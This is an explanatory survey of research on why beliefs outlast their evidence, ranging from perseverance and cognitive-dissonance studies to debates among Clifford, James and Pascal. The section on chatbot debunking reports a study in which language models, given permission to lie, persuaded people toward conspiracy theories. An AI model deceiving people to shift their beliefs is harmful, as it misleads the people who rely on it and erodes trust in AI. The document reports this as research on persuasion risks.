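Ross and colleagues suggested that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student with a high score might remember that she once noticed a friend's low mood before anyone else did. She still has that memory after the researchers retract the score. It may be accurate, but she found it by looking for signs of talent, so treating it as a fair sample of her past is a form of selection neglect. Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) later had people read case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The readers kept much of their new opinion after learning that the cases were invented, especially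 if they had written down why it might be true.

Students in the study by Ross and colleagues kept beliefs about themselves that were based on false scores, even after the researchers admitted the scores were false. Wishful thinking can't explain this, because students kept unflattering beliefs as well as flattering ones. That also counts against the idea that people revise beliefs mainly to protect themselves. Students might have distrusted the correction because it came from researchers who had just admitted lying. But the effect on students' views of themselves largely disappeared when the researchers also described how beliefs outlast their evidence and warned students that it might happen to them. Students apparently hadn't rejected the correction so much as failed to see how much the false scores had influenced their other beliefs.

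### Sacred values and religious belief

Evidence and argument may also fail because a person thinks it wrong even to weigh the matter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value "sacred" when a community refuses to trade it against ordinary goods such as money. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital director who had to choose between saving a five-year-old boy and saving the hospital a million dollars. They disapproved of the director if he chose the money, and they thought less of him if he chose the boy after long thought than if he did so at once.

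In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked about peace deals that involved giving up something sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to the deal increased opposition among people who treated these values as absolute. A sincere, purely symbolic concession from the other side reduced it.

A sacred value can stop people from using facts, and no observation could refute it because it is not a belief about facts. Tetlock and colleagues asked people to set fire insurance premiums for different neighbourhoods. Many were willing to charge more where fires were more common, until they learned that the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly black. Liberal participants then tended to refuse to use the fire rates. They knew the rates but thought it would be unjust to act on them, whereas the Harvard doctors who neglected the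 base rate never thought of it. A person can reasonably hold the participants' view while accepting the statistics.

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a similar distinction within belief. In a 2014 paper and in his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), he argues that much of what people call religious belief is an attitude distinct from factual belief, and he calls it religious credence. A factual belief, such as that the shop shuts at six, guides a person wherever she is, even while she is pretending something else. She also gives it up, often without deciding to, when she finds the shop open at seven. Religious credence, he argues, is mostly active in certain settings, such as a service or a funeral. People elaborate it freely, accept it from special authorities, and regard holding it as a virtue. On his account, it survives contrary evidence because its function does not include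 responding to such evidence.

Rita Astuti and Paul Harris did fieldwork among the Vezo of Madagascar. When they told people a story about a man who had died in a clinic, most said that his mind had stopped working. When the story mentioned his tomb and the family's rituals, more people said that he could still know or want things. The same people seem to have two attitudes to the dead, and the setting brings out one or the other.

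Critics accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion that religious beliefs are a different kind of attitude from factual ones. Neil Levy replied that ordinary factual beliefs also come and go with the setting, as when a person knows a fact in an examination but fails to use it in the kitchen. He thinks religious beliefs do this more often because they are hard to square with intuition and people need reminders of them. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne pointed to parents who let a sick child die because they trusted prayer over medicine, which is hard to understand if they didn't think prayer would work.

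Both sides may be right about different people. Van Leeuwen doesn't claim that every religious belief is a credence, and the parents Boudry and Coyne describe seem to hold a factual belief in his sense. But this makes his theory harder to test, since believers who ignore their creed on weekdays count as support and those who make great sacrifices for it count as exceptions. *Toward a cognitive science of beliefs*, an introductory survey, places his question within the wider one of whether some beliefs have functions other than being true.

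### The flood that did not come

The most famous case of a belief surviving disproof involved people who had made great sacrifices for it. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages through her handwriting. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Charles Laughead, a physician, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting the prophecy with his wife, Lillian. The group learned a password for boarding the saucers and removed the metal from their clothes.

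The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all posing as believers, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, no saucer came, and before dawn Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters began telephoning them. The book concludes that people who are deeply committed to a belief, and are among others who share it, may believe it more firmly after it proves false and try harder to win converts. A year later Festinger built on the case in his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions, and change something to reduce the clash.

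Martin's new message was the best possible kind of blame-shifting excuse. It implied that believers should expect no flood that December, so the flood's absence no longer conflicted with their creed.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this story against Festinger's recently unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had already been seeking converts for months. A magazine had published Laughead's announcement, although *When Prophecy Fails* says no one seems to have done so, and Martin had complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high school students. The later burst of calls to the press was therefore not a clear change, and because reporters had mocked the group for days, its members had an ordinary motive for giving their own side.

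Kelly also found that the researchers had shaped the events they described. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and made an emotional speech about faith, and Riecken came back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Festinger's notes record that Martin brightened at once and began to write the message about the light. Another observer pretended to receive messages from space. By one count, researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

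The belief didn't last long either, and the group soon broke up. Martin told a magazine editor in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and in the 24 volumes of her later teachings she never defended the prophecy or the message that replaced it. Festinger's two books conflict, since the first describes many half-hearted members and the second says that 25 to 30 people believed completely.

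Kelly's evidence on the early recruiting and on Riecken's part in the night is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His conclusion that every major claim in the book is false goes further than the evidence. He found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted, and some members kept the faith for at least a few days. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objected that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly had already answered this objection by pointing out that *When Prophecy Fails* treated the failures of other prophets as disproving only their particular prophecies, not religion in general. By the same standard, a lasting belief in UFOs doesn't count as holding on to a disproved belief.

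Cognitive dissonance theory doesn't depend on this one case. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones defends it by pointing to many later experiments, and *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* notes that Festinger and his co-authors set five conditions for a belief to grow stronger after disproof and never said that it always would. But the later evidence has problems too. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a classic dissonance experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that feeling free to refuse should affect people's opinions afterward, but the laboratories found that it made no difference.

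Other failed prophecies give the 1956 account little support. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that expected a catastrophe and didn't seek converts when it failed to happen, and studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions reduced conviction or recruiting. Scholars of religion have nevertheless long held that such groups usually survive. Kelly attributes this view to a biased sample, because a group that collapses within weeks leaves few members to interview. He checked five groups that an influential review had listed as survivors and found that two had fallen apart at once and a third had lost many members.

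Unlike the woman with the statue, Martin's followers had a predicted date and had gone out into the garden to look for themselves, so they couldn't blame unreliable observers. That may explain why they gave up the specific prophecy so quickly. The looser belief in messages from space, which had never ruled anything out, survived for the rest of Martin's life.

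## Does better evidence change beliefs people are attached to?

Dorothy Martin's followers could check her prophecy for themselves, but on politics, science and history, people mostly learn they are wrong from a news report or an argument, which they can doubt. For some years researchers also worried that correcting a false belief could even strengthen it.

### The backfire effect

The worry came largely from an experiment with students. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) showed 130 American undergraduates a mock news article about a 2004 campaign speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The warning could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. Some copies also described the official Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active weapons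 programme. The students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons before the invasion and hid or destroyed them as the troops arrived.

Among the 97 students who weren't conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement rose from 32% to 64%. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people may argue against an unwelcome report so hard that they end up with more reasons for their old view. They doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, because someone who distrusts a report should ignore it. But a reader who thinks the press is wrong more often than right can sensibly shift toward the opposite of what it reports, as Paul did with the road safety agency.

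The result also depended on only 33 people divided between two versions of an article, so a few different answers would have erased it. The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler gave 197 students a simpler version, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. But in the same round, a correction about tax cuts backfired among conservatives.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. It found none that reliably backfired by strengthening the false belief, even on the polarised subjects where this seemed most likely. The journalism site Poynter (2016) reported early results covering 36 topics, in which only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording removed the effect. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections worked on 85% of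 the issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín found that corrections of false claims about science had an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. But even Chan and Albarracín's average was positive, so it isn't evidence that corrections generally backfire.

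### Moving in parallel

Corrections rarely backfire, but Democrats and Republicans who read the same facts usually still disagree afterwards. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2022) explains why. In a series of randomised trials, he found that almost everyone moved at least a little towards the information they had read, and that people on opposite sides moved by about the same amount. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, he gives the example of a finding that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. Both supporters and opponents would like the policy more after reading it, but "they will still disagree". If supporters went from 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale and opponents from 30 to 35, the gap would still be 40 points.

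Bayes' rule predicts roughly parallel movement when people give the evidence the same likelihood ratio. Suppose one woman thinks it 80% likely that free lunches keep pupils in school, and another thinks it 20% likely. A study with a ratio of 1.5 would move them to 86% and 27%, narrowing the gap only from 60 points to 58. Ten independent studies of that strength would take them to over 99% and about 94%. The gap can therefore remain after any one study and still close after many, provided that both women see all of them, which they may not if they read different newspapers.

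An experiment that compares the average movement of two groups could easily miss a bias as small as the one Thaler measured, so equal movement doesn't show that wishes have no effect. Still, both his result and Coppock's suggest that wishes don't usually stop people from learning.

### Facts, opinions and votes

Changing what a person thinks is true, changing what she supports, and making either change last are different outcomes, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Nyhan and Reifler's review of earlier research shows that people's factual beliefs can change without their policy opinions changing. In a telephone survey in Illinois, James Kuklinski and colleagues gave some people facts about welfare programmes, and their opinions on welfare policy didn't change. The researchers then tried a more direct method, asking students to guess the share of the national budget spent on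 welfare and immediately telling some of them the right figure, and this did change opinions. Martin Gilens also changed opinions about crime and foreign aid by supplying facts. But when John Sides and Jack Citrin corrected people's estimates of how many immigrants lived in the United States, attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

Someone can accept the true number of immigrants and still oppose immigration, because her opinion may never have depended on the number. So an unchanged attitude doesn't prove that she rejected the fact or reasoned badly about it.

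Argyle et al. (2025) showed people political messages, written by a language model, that argued against their views. The messages changed people's attitudes on the issue and raised their support for candidates who took the position the messages argued for. These were survey answers, which may not match what people do on election day.

In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, argues that false beliefs survive for years mainly because the benefits of corrections fade, or because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. On this view, researchers should worry less about corrections backfiring and more about their effects fading.

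### Unwelcome feedback fades

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people an intelligence test and then good or bad feedback on how they ranked. Some reported their beliefs about their rank soon afterwards, and others a month later. Both kinds of feedback changed beliefs at first, but after a month the effect of the bad feedback had faded while the effect of the good feedback remained. People were also worse at recalling bad feedback.

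The fading apparently takes longer than a laboratory session. Zimmermann found no difference between people who reported their beliefs at once and those who waited 15 minutes. Most economists who looked for a stronger response to good news measured beliefs within minutes, which may help explain their mixed results. Suppose a student who thinks it 50% likely that she is in the top half gets one good message and one bad one, each strong enough to triple the odds in its direction. She should still be at 50%. If she has forgotten the bad message a month later, she will be at 75%, even though she updated correctly on the day.

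Ordinary forgetting would weaken the effect of both kinds of feedback, so the difference between them suggests that wishful thinking plays a part. Zimmermann also found that the bias shrank when people had an incentive to hold accurate beliefs.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a belief by avoiding the evidence. Psychologists and economists call this information avoidance when the information is free and would help them. Given Good's result about free evidence, a wish to choose well can't explain this, so people must have another reason, such as fear of what they would learn.

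Avoidance is hard to prove outside the laboratory, because someone who skips a medical test may be busy or may doubt that the test is reliable. *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2021) removed such explanations. Participants chose what kind of feedback to get about either their rank on an intelligence test or a randomly drawn number. They earned more if their final beliefs were accurate, so everyone had a reason to pick the most informative kind.

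People were less likely to choose the more informative feedback when it was about their intelligence than when it was about a random number. Many preferred feedback that made bad news less obvious, much as a student might choose a supervisor who says nothing when the work is poor. Participants who got bad news in this form adjusted their beliefs too little, but only when it concerned their intelligence, and they remained overconfident on average. A general dislike of complicated feedback can't explain the difference, because people had the same choice with the random number but no threat to their self-image.

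### Arguing with a machine about a conspiracy

Evidence seems unlikely to change belief in conspiracy theories, since many psychologists think people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need, such as a wish for control or certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and different believers rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address most of their reasons.

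The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A large language model, which is a statistical system trained to predict text and usually adjusted by further training, summarised the theory in one sentence. Participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Most then spent about eight minutes in a written conversation with the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory and respond to the evidence they had given. The others talked with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

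Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These are drops of about 20% from the starting level. The effect was just as large ten days and two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to them. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly.

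In the first study, the average rating fell from about 82 to about 65. If we read the ratings as probabilities, a Bayesian would make the same change after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. That is a large effect for eight minutes, but only 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale. The rest still thought the theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

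In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, though the detailed figures above come from the original paper. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team.

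### Facts, messenger or conversation?

The 2024 experiments couldn't show why the conversations worked, because each one combined evidence with politeness, personal attention and a machine speaker. *Just the facts* (2025) varied these features across eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 people. Most changes made little difference, but the effect largely disappeared when researchers told the model not to use facts and evidence.

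Chatbots probably don't change believers' minds by seeming neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this explanation with 955 people, some of whom thought they were talking to a human. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, from 2026, goes further and concludes that chatbots succeed despite seeming to be AI. However, in the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more.

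The evidence on tailoring is less clear. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with a model reduced that belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, but it didn't matter whether the model tailored its arguments to people's information or to their values. Argyle and colleagues found that a single generic message persuaded people about as well as a customised or interactive one. But they studied policy opinions, and a generic message may do worse against conspiracy theories, where different believers have collected different evidence.

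*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* supports that guess. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 789 people who suspected a conspiracy took part in the study. Talking with a language model reduced their belief by 0.38 standard deviations and worked better than a fixed fact sheet. Few facts were available so soon, and the researchers attributed part of the effect to the model's encouragement of caution and critical thinking. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes further work on theories that are still emerging.

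Beliefs linked to prejudice can shift as well. In an experiment published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, 1,224 people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories had similar conversations, this time with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their belief in the theories fell, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

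In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has to be accurate to persuade people in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed models to argue either for or against it, with permission to lie. Models arguing for the theory raised belief substantially, models arguing against it lowered belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and said they trusted AI more.

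The most serious objection to the hopeful reading of the 2024 result is that people in these conversations responded to what looked like evidence, and most of them couldn't check it on the spot. Someone who can't tell an invented document from a real one will give both the same likelihood ratio, so she can update perfectly and still end up further from the truth. A conversational style may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong.

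Some of the 2026 results are more encouraging. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the very large changes of mind than arguments for it did, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make such a case.

All of these studies also relied on people who had agreed to take part, usually for money. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that committed members of conspiracy groups might react differently, and that few entrenched believers would probably choose to talk to such a chatbot. Castagnetti and Schmacker's participants turned down the clearest feedback about themselves even when it was free and they were paid for accuracy, so an unpaid believer at home has even less reason to start a conversation with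 the chatbot.

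## Is it ever reasonable to believe more than the evidence shows?

Whether it is reasonable to believe more than the evidence shows depends partly on what "reasonable" means. A belief can fit the evidence, benefit its holder or be morally right to hold, and it may meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Someone who never discusses her conspiracy theory with a well-informed critic may be happier for it, and if she harms nobody, it isn't obvious what she has done wrong. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford thought that such a person wrongs everybody, while the American psychologist and philosopher William James thought that it is sometimes acceptable to believe without enough evidence.

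### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old and poorly built, and he suspects that he should pay for an expensive overhaul. He reminds himself that it has come home safely many times, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops doubting the honesty of its builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money.

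Clifford held a shipowner guilty of the deaths when his ship sank, because he had come to believe it was safe by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He argued that the owner is just as guilty, since the only difference is luck. A Bayesian would also judge a belief by the evidence available at the time, not by how things turned out.

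Many readers will agree with Clifford about the ship, but he went further and concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He included trivial beliefs for two reasons. Each careless belief makes a person more willing to accept others like it, and if she doesn't care whether her beliefs are true, the people around her will take less care to tell her the truth. He said that a man too busy to study a question should also have no time to believe anything about it. He was less strict about testimony, and thought a person may take a chemist's word about a reaction because the chemist is in a position to know and others can check.

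Evidentialism is the view that people should believe things only on evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), moderate evidentialists allow exceptions where little is at stake, such as believing that there is still milk in the fridge. Clifford's claim that small lapses from this rule lead to general credulity is a prediction about behaviour, and he offered no data for it.

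Philosophers have also argued that a strict follower of Clifford's rule would have to keep asking for evidence until she reached questions nobody can answer, such as what evidence she has that her senses are reliable. Van Inwagen notes this argument in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, but his own complaint is that people apply the rule to religion and not to politics or philosophy, where intelligent people who know the same arguments disagree just as much. In *The Cliffordian Virtue*, Zamulinski defends a milder version, in which trying to follow the rule is a virtue even if nobody fully succeeds.

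### When evidence cannot decide

James replied to Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*. He accepted that people can't believe whatever they like. For example, a man with two one-dollar bills in his pocket can't make himself certain that they add up to a hundred dollars. He also thought scientists should usually wait for the evidence. But he argued that feeling may, and must, decide between two beliefs if the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice meets three conditions.

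William James thought it reasonable to believe more than the evidence shows only when the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both beliefs seem like real possibilities to the person, and forced if she can't avoid choosing. Someone told to go out with an umbrella or without one can stay at home, but someone told to accept a truth or go without it has no third option. A momentous choice is like a one-time invitation to join a polar expedition. James thought that for many of his listeners the choice between religious belief and unbelief met all three conditions. If religion is true and does believers good in this life, he argued, a person who waits for proof loses that good as surely as one who rejects religion.

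His central argument is that a person who cares about the truth has two aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also has no true beliefs. In modern terms, suppose that a true belief is worth 1 to her, a false belief costs her c, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Believing a claim then pays on average if

P(true) > c / (1 + c)

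If she minds an error as much as she values a truth, c is 1 and she should believe whatever is more likely than not. If she minds it 19 times as much, she should wait until she is 95% sure. She can learn from evidence how probable a claim is, but not how much to mind being wrong. James therefore saw Clifford's caution as a feeling too, the fear of being fooled, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

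The value of truth gives a good reply to anyone who thinks that evidence alone settles how probable a claim must be before we believe it, but it justifies less than it may seem to. If someone counted a false belief as less bad than a true belief is good, they would have to believe both a claim and its opposite whenever the two were about equally probable. So the value of truth can justify believing a claim that is 60% likely but not one that is 10% likely. To justify more than this, William James had to appeal to the benefits of religious belief.

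James knew that critics would accuse him of licensing wishful thinking, and answered that his conditions rule out superstition because an absurd belief is never live. But he had also said that hope, fear, prejudice and upbringing determine which beliefs are live for a person. Belief in flying saucers was certainly live for some of Dorothy Martin's followers in 1954. Their choice was momentous, and it was forced because a date had been set for the flood. Only James's requirement that the evidence can't settle the question excludes their belief, and the person who wants to believe has to judge whether the evidence settles it. The students who found flaws mainly in the capital punishment study they disliked would probably have thought the evidence more evenly balanced than it was, or in their favor.

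### Beliefs that help make themselves true

James's argument is stronger for beliefs that affect the facts. Someone who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will be warm and trusting, and may be liked as a result. Suppose Paul is 80% likely to like Ruth if she expects him to, because she will be friendly, but only 20% likely to if she expects him not to. The evidence will support whichever expectation she adopts, so she can choose the pleasanter one without believing anything against the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that if a person knows her confidence helps to bring something about, that knowledge may itself be evidence, in which case Clifford would have no objection.

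The shipowner can't use this defence, because his confidence has no effect on whether the ship is sound. The defence also justifies only as much confidence as the facts support. In the encyclopedia's example, a man with cancer reads that patients who firmly believe they will survive are more likely to. If his belief raised his chances from 10% to 20%, it would be worth having, but if he were certain of surviving, he would still be far too confident. However, a 2002 review by Mark Petticrew and colleagues found little consistent evidence that patients' ways of coping affect survival from cancer.

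In another of James's cases, a few armed men rob a whole train because they can rely on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will join him if he resists. If all the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, they would all be right. But a passenger who is the only one to believe this will probably be shot. The belief makes itself true only if enough passengers share it, so each one needs some evidence about the others.

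### Pascal's wager

In the notes published as his *Pensées*, Pascal argued on practical grounds that people should believe in God whether or not they can find evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the usual modern reconstruction, in which a person can bet on God or against God, and each result has a value.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
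| Bet on God | Infinite | Finite |
| Bet against God | Finite | Finite |

If p is the probability that God exists, betting on God has an expected value of

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

Betting against God has a finite expected value. However small the probability that God exists, as long as it isn't zero, belief is the better bet, even if it means giving up many pleasures.

The same reasoning would support belief in any god who rewards believers infinitely, as Denis Diderot noted when he wrote that an imam could argue the same way. Some defenders answer that when several bets have infinite value, a person should choose the most probable one. That is sensible, but she then needs evidence about which god is most likely to exist, and Pascal had tried to do without such evidence.

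The infinite reward causes a second problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so her plan has the same expected value as Pascal's. Even someone who ignores the wager has some chance of ending up a believer, so his plan has infinite expected value too. A finite reward would avoid this, but then the bet would be a bad one if the probability that God exists were small enough. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, examine these and other versions of the wager and find problems with each.

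Even if the calculation in Pascal's wager were right, it would show that believing in God is in our interest, not that God exists. Pascal knew that nobody can believe at will, so he advised unbelievers to go to mass and take holy water until belief came. People therefore have some indirect control over their beliefs, and Clifford blamed the shipowner in his example for using that control. James objected that belief adopted after such a calculation would lack the soul of faith, and that God might take particular pleasure in refusing such believers their reward.

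### Acting without believing

Pascal ran together two questions that often have different answers, namely what to believe and what to do. Clifford kept them apart when he wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief. A short calculation shows when. Let p be the probability of some danger. A false alarm, which is a precaution against a danger that isn't there, costs F. A miss, which is a failure to take precautions against a real one, costs M. Taking the precaution has the lower expected cost if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

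p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold for taking precautions is 1 / 100, or 1%. At that probability, the danger is real in an average of one case out of 100. Over those 100 cases, someone who always takes precautions has 99 false alarms, which do 99 units of harm in total, while someone who never does has one miss, which also does 99. If the danger is more than 1% likely, taking precautions does less harm.

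If overhauling a sound ship costs 1 and losing an unsound one costs 99, an owner who is 95% sure that his ship is sound should still overhaul it, because a 5% chance of losing 99 is an expected loss of about 5. He can do this without becoming any less sure of the ship. Ruth can likewise keep the confidential file from Paul because a leak would be ruinous, without thinking him dishonest. The people asked about the poisonous apples could have given the father the lower estimate and still recommended the fence.

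Clifford thought the owner had to inspect the ship whatever he believed, but that this wasn't enough. He argued that a man who is already convinced, or even wants to be, can't inspect a ship as fairly as a man in real doubt. The experiments on medical tests support this, since people who liked the result stopped checking sooner.

The rule is hard to apply when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 1%, a person has to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and few people can do that without records. The threshold also shrinks towards zero as the harm from a miss grows. If that harm is infinite, any possibility of it justifies any precaution, and the rule has the same problems as Pascal's wager.

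### Do higher stakes make knowledge harder?

Some philosophers think stakes affect what a person knows as well as what she should do. In a case Keith DeRose described in 1992, a man wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If nothing depends on when he pays in the cheque, he can say he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. But if the cheque has to clear by Monday to prevent a disaster, it seems right for him to say, with the same evidence, that he doesn't know and had better check.

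DeRose's own explanation was that the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others. Jason Stanley argued in 2005 that the man's practical situation affects whether he knows. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a similar view, arguing that if a person knows something, she can reasonably rely on it when deciding what to do. On this view, the man with the urgent cheque doesn't know that the bank will be open, because he can't reasonably go home and rely on it.

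If knowledge depends on what is at stake, odd consequences follow. Two customers in a bank queue could have the same memory of its opening hours, yet only the one with less at stake would know that it opens on Saturdays. A stranger could destroy a person's knowledge by offering her a large enough bet. Jessica Brown also attacked the link between knowledge and action with the example of a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and checks the notes before operating that afternoon. A nurse can say that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should check anyway. The action threshold explains why, since checking the notes takes little time and removing the wrong kidney would be catastrophic.

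Experiments have given mixed results on whether the stakes affect how people use the word "know". Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no typos, and they gave higher numbers when more depended on the essay. But a large international study by David Rose and colleagues (2019) found little sign that stakes affect whether people say someone knows something. The threshold already accounts for the extra checking, so the case for also changing what counts as knowledge looks weak.

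### Can a feeling be evidence?

James let feelings decide when the evidence could not, but some philosophers think a feeling can itself be a source of evidence. Ronald de Sousa, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), compared emotions to perceptions. Just as people see that an apple is red, they may feel that a remark is insulting or a place dangerous. Sabine Döring developed the comparison in the 2000s. On her account, fear of a dog can give a person a reason to believe the dog is dangerous without further argument, as seeing a red apple gives her a reason to believe it is red. The comparison also explains why a passenger can know that flying is safe and still be afraid, much as a person can know from measuring two lines that they are equal and still see one as longer.

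Michael Brady objected in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that people treat emotions and perceptions differently. Nobody normally needs a reason for seeing an apple as red. But it makes sense to ask a woman frightened by a dog why she is afraid, and her fear draws her attention to possible reasons, such as the dog's teeth and missing lead. If she finds nothing threatening, she ought to doubt the fear. In Brady's view, the teeth and missing lead, rather than her fear, justify her belief that the dog is dangerous.

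Likelihood ratios can settle part of this dispute. Ruth's unease about Paul had a ratio of 2 when something in his manner caused it, so it is evidence even if she can't say what that was. Once she realises that it came from his pause before an answer, counting both the pause and the unease would count the same evidence twice. Brady is therefore right that the reason behind a feeling replaces it, but until Ruth finds the reason, the feeling can stand in for it.

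Calculating a ratio is harder for values. For indignation, it would require knowing how often people feel it when there has been a real injustice, and so some other way of detecting injustice. Defenders of the perceptual view can reply that people cannot check their eyesight without using their senses either. But people with normal sight agree about the colour of apples far more than indignant people agree about what is unjust.

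### Loyal friends and reasonable disagreement

Friendship seems to call for some generosity in what we believe about our friends. In an example from Simon Keller (2004), a woman is about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually bad. Keller argues that her friend should be readier to like them than he would be if a stranger had written them. Sarah Stroud (2006) made a similar argument about hearing damaging stories about a friend. A good friend looks harder for flaws in the story and for innocent explanations, and ends up thinking less badly of the person than a neutral listener would. Both concluded that friendship can conflict with ordinary standards of good reasoning.

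Some of this generosity comes simply from having better information. Suppose Ruth has known a friend for 20 years and is 95% sure that he is honest, while a stranger would say 70%. Both then hear an accusation that is four times as likely if he is dishonest. Ruth's odds that he is honest fall from 19:1 to 19:4, which leaves her 83% sure, while the stranger falls to 37%. She still trusts him, but she has not been partial. Stroud and Keller need cases where someone believes more about a friend than a neutral person with the same 20 years of knowledge would. In those cases, Stroud describes the same extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence that psychologists found in the experiments on motivated reasoning.

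A loyal person can defend her friend in public, ask for his side of the story and refuse to spread the accusation even if she isn't sure that it is false. If he really has started drinking heavily, a friend who can't believe it won't help him.

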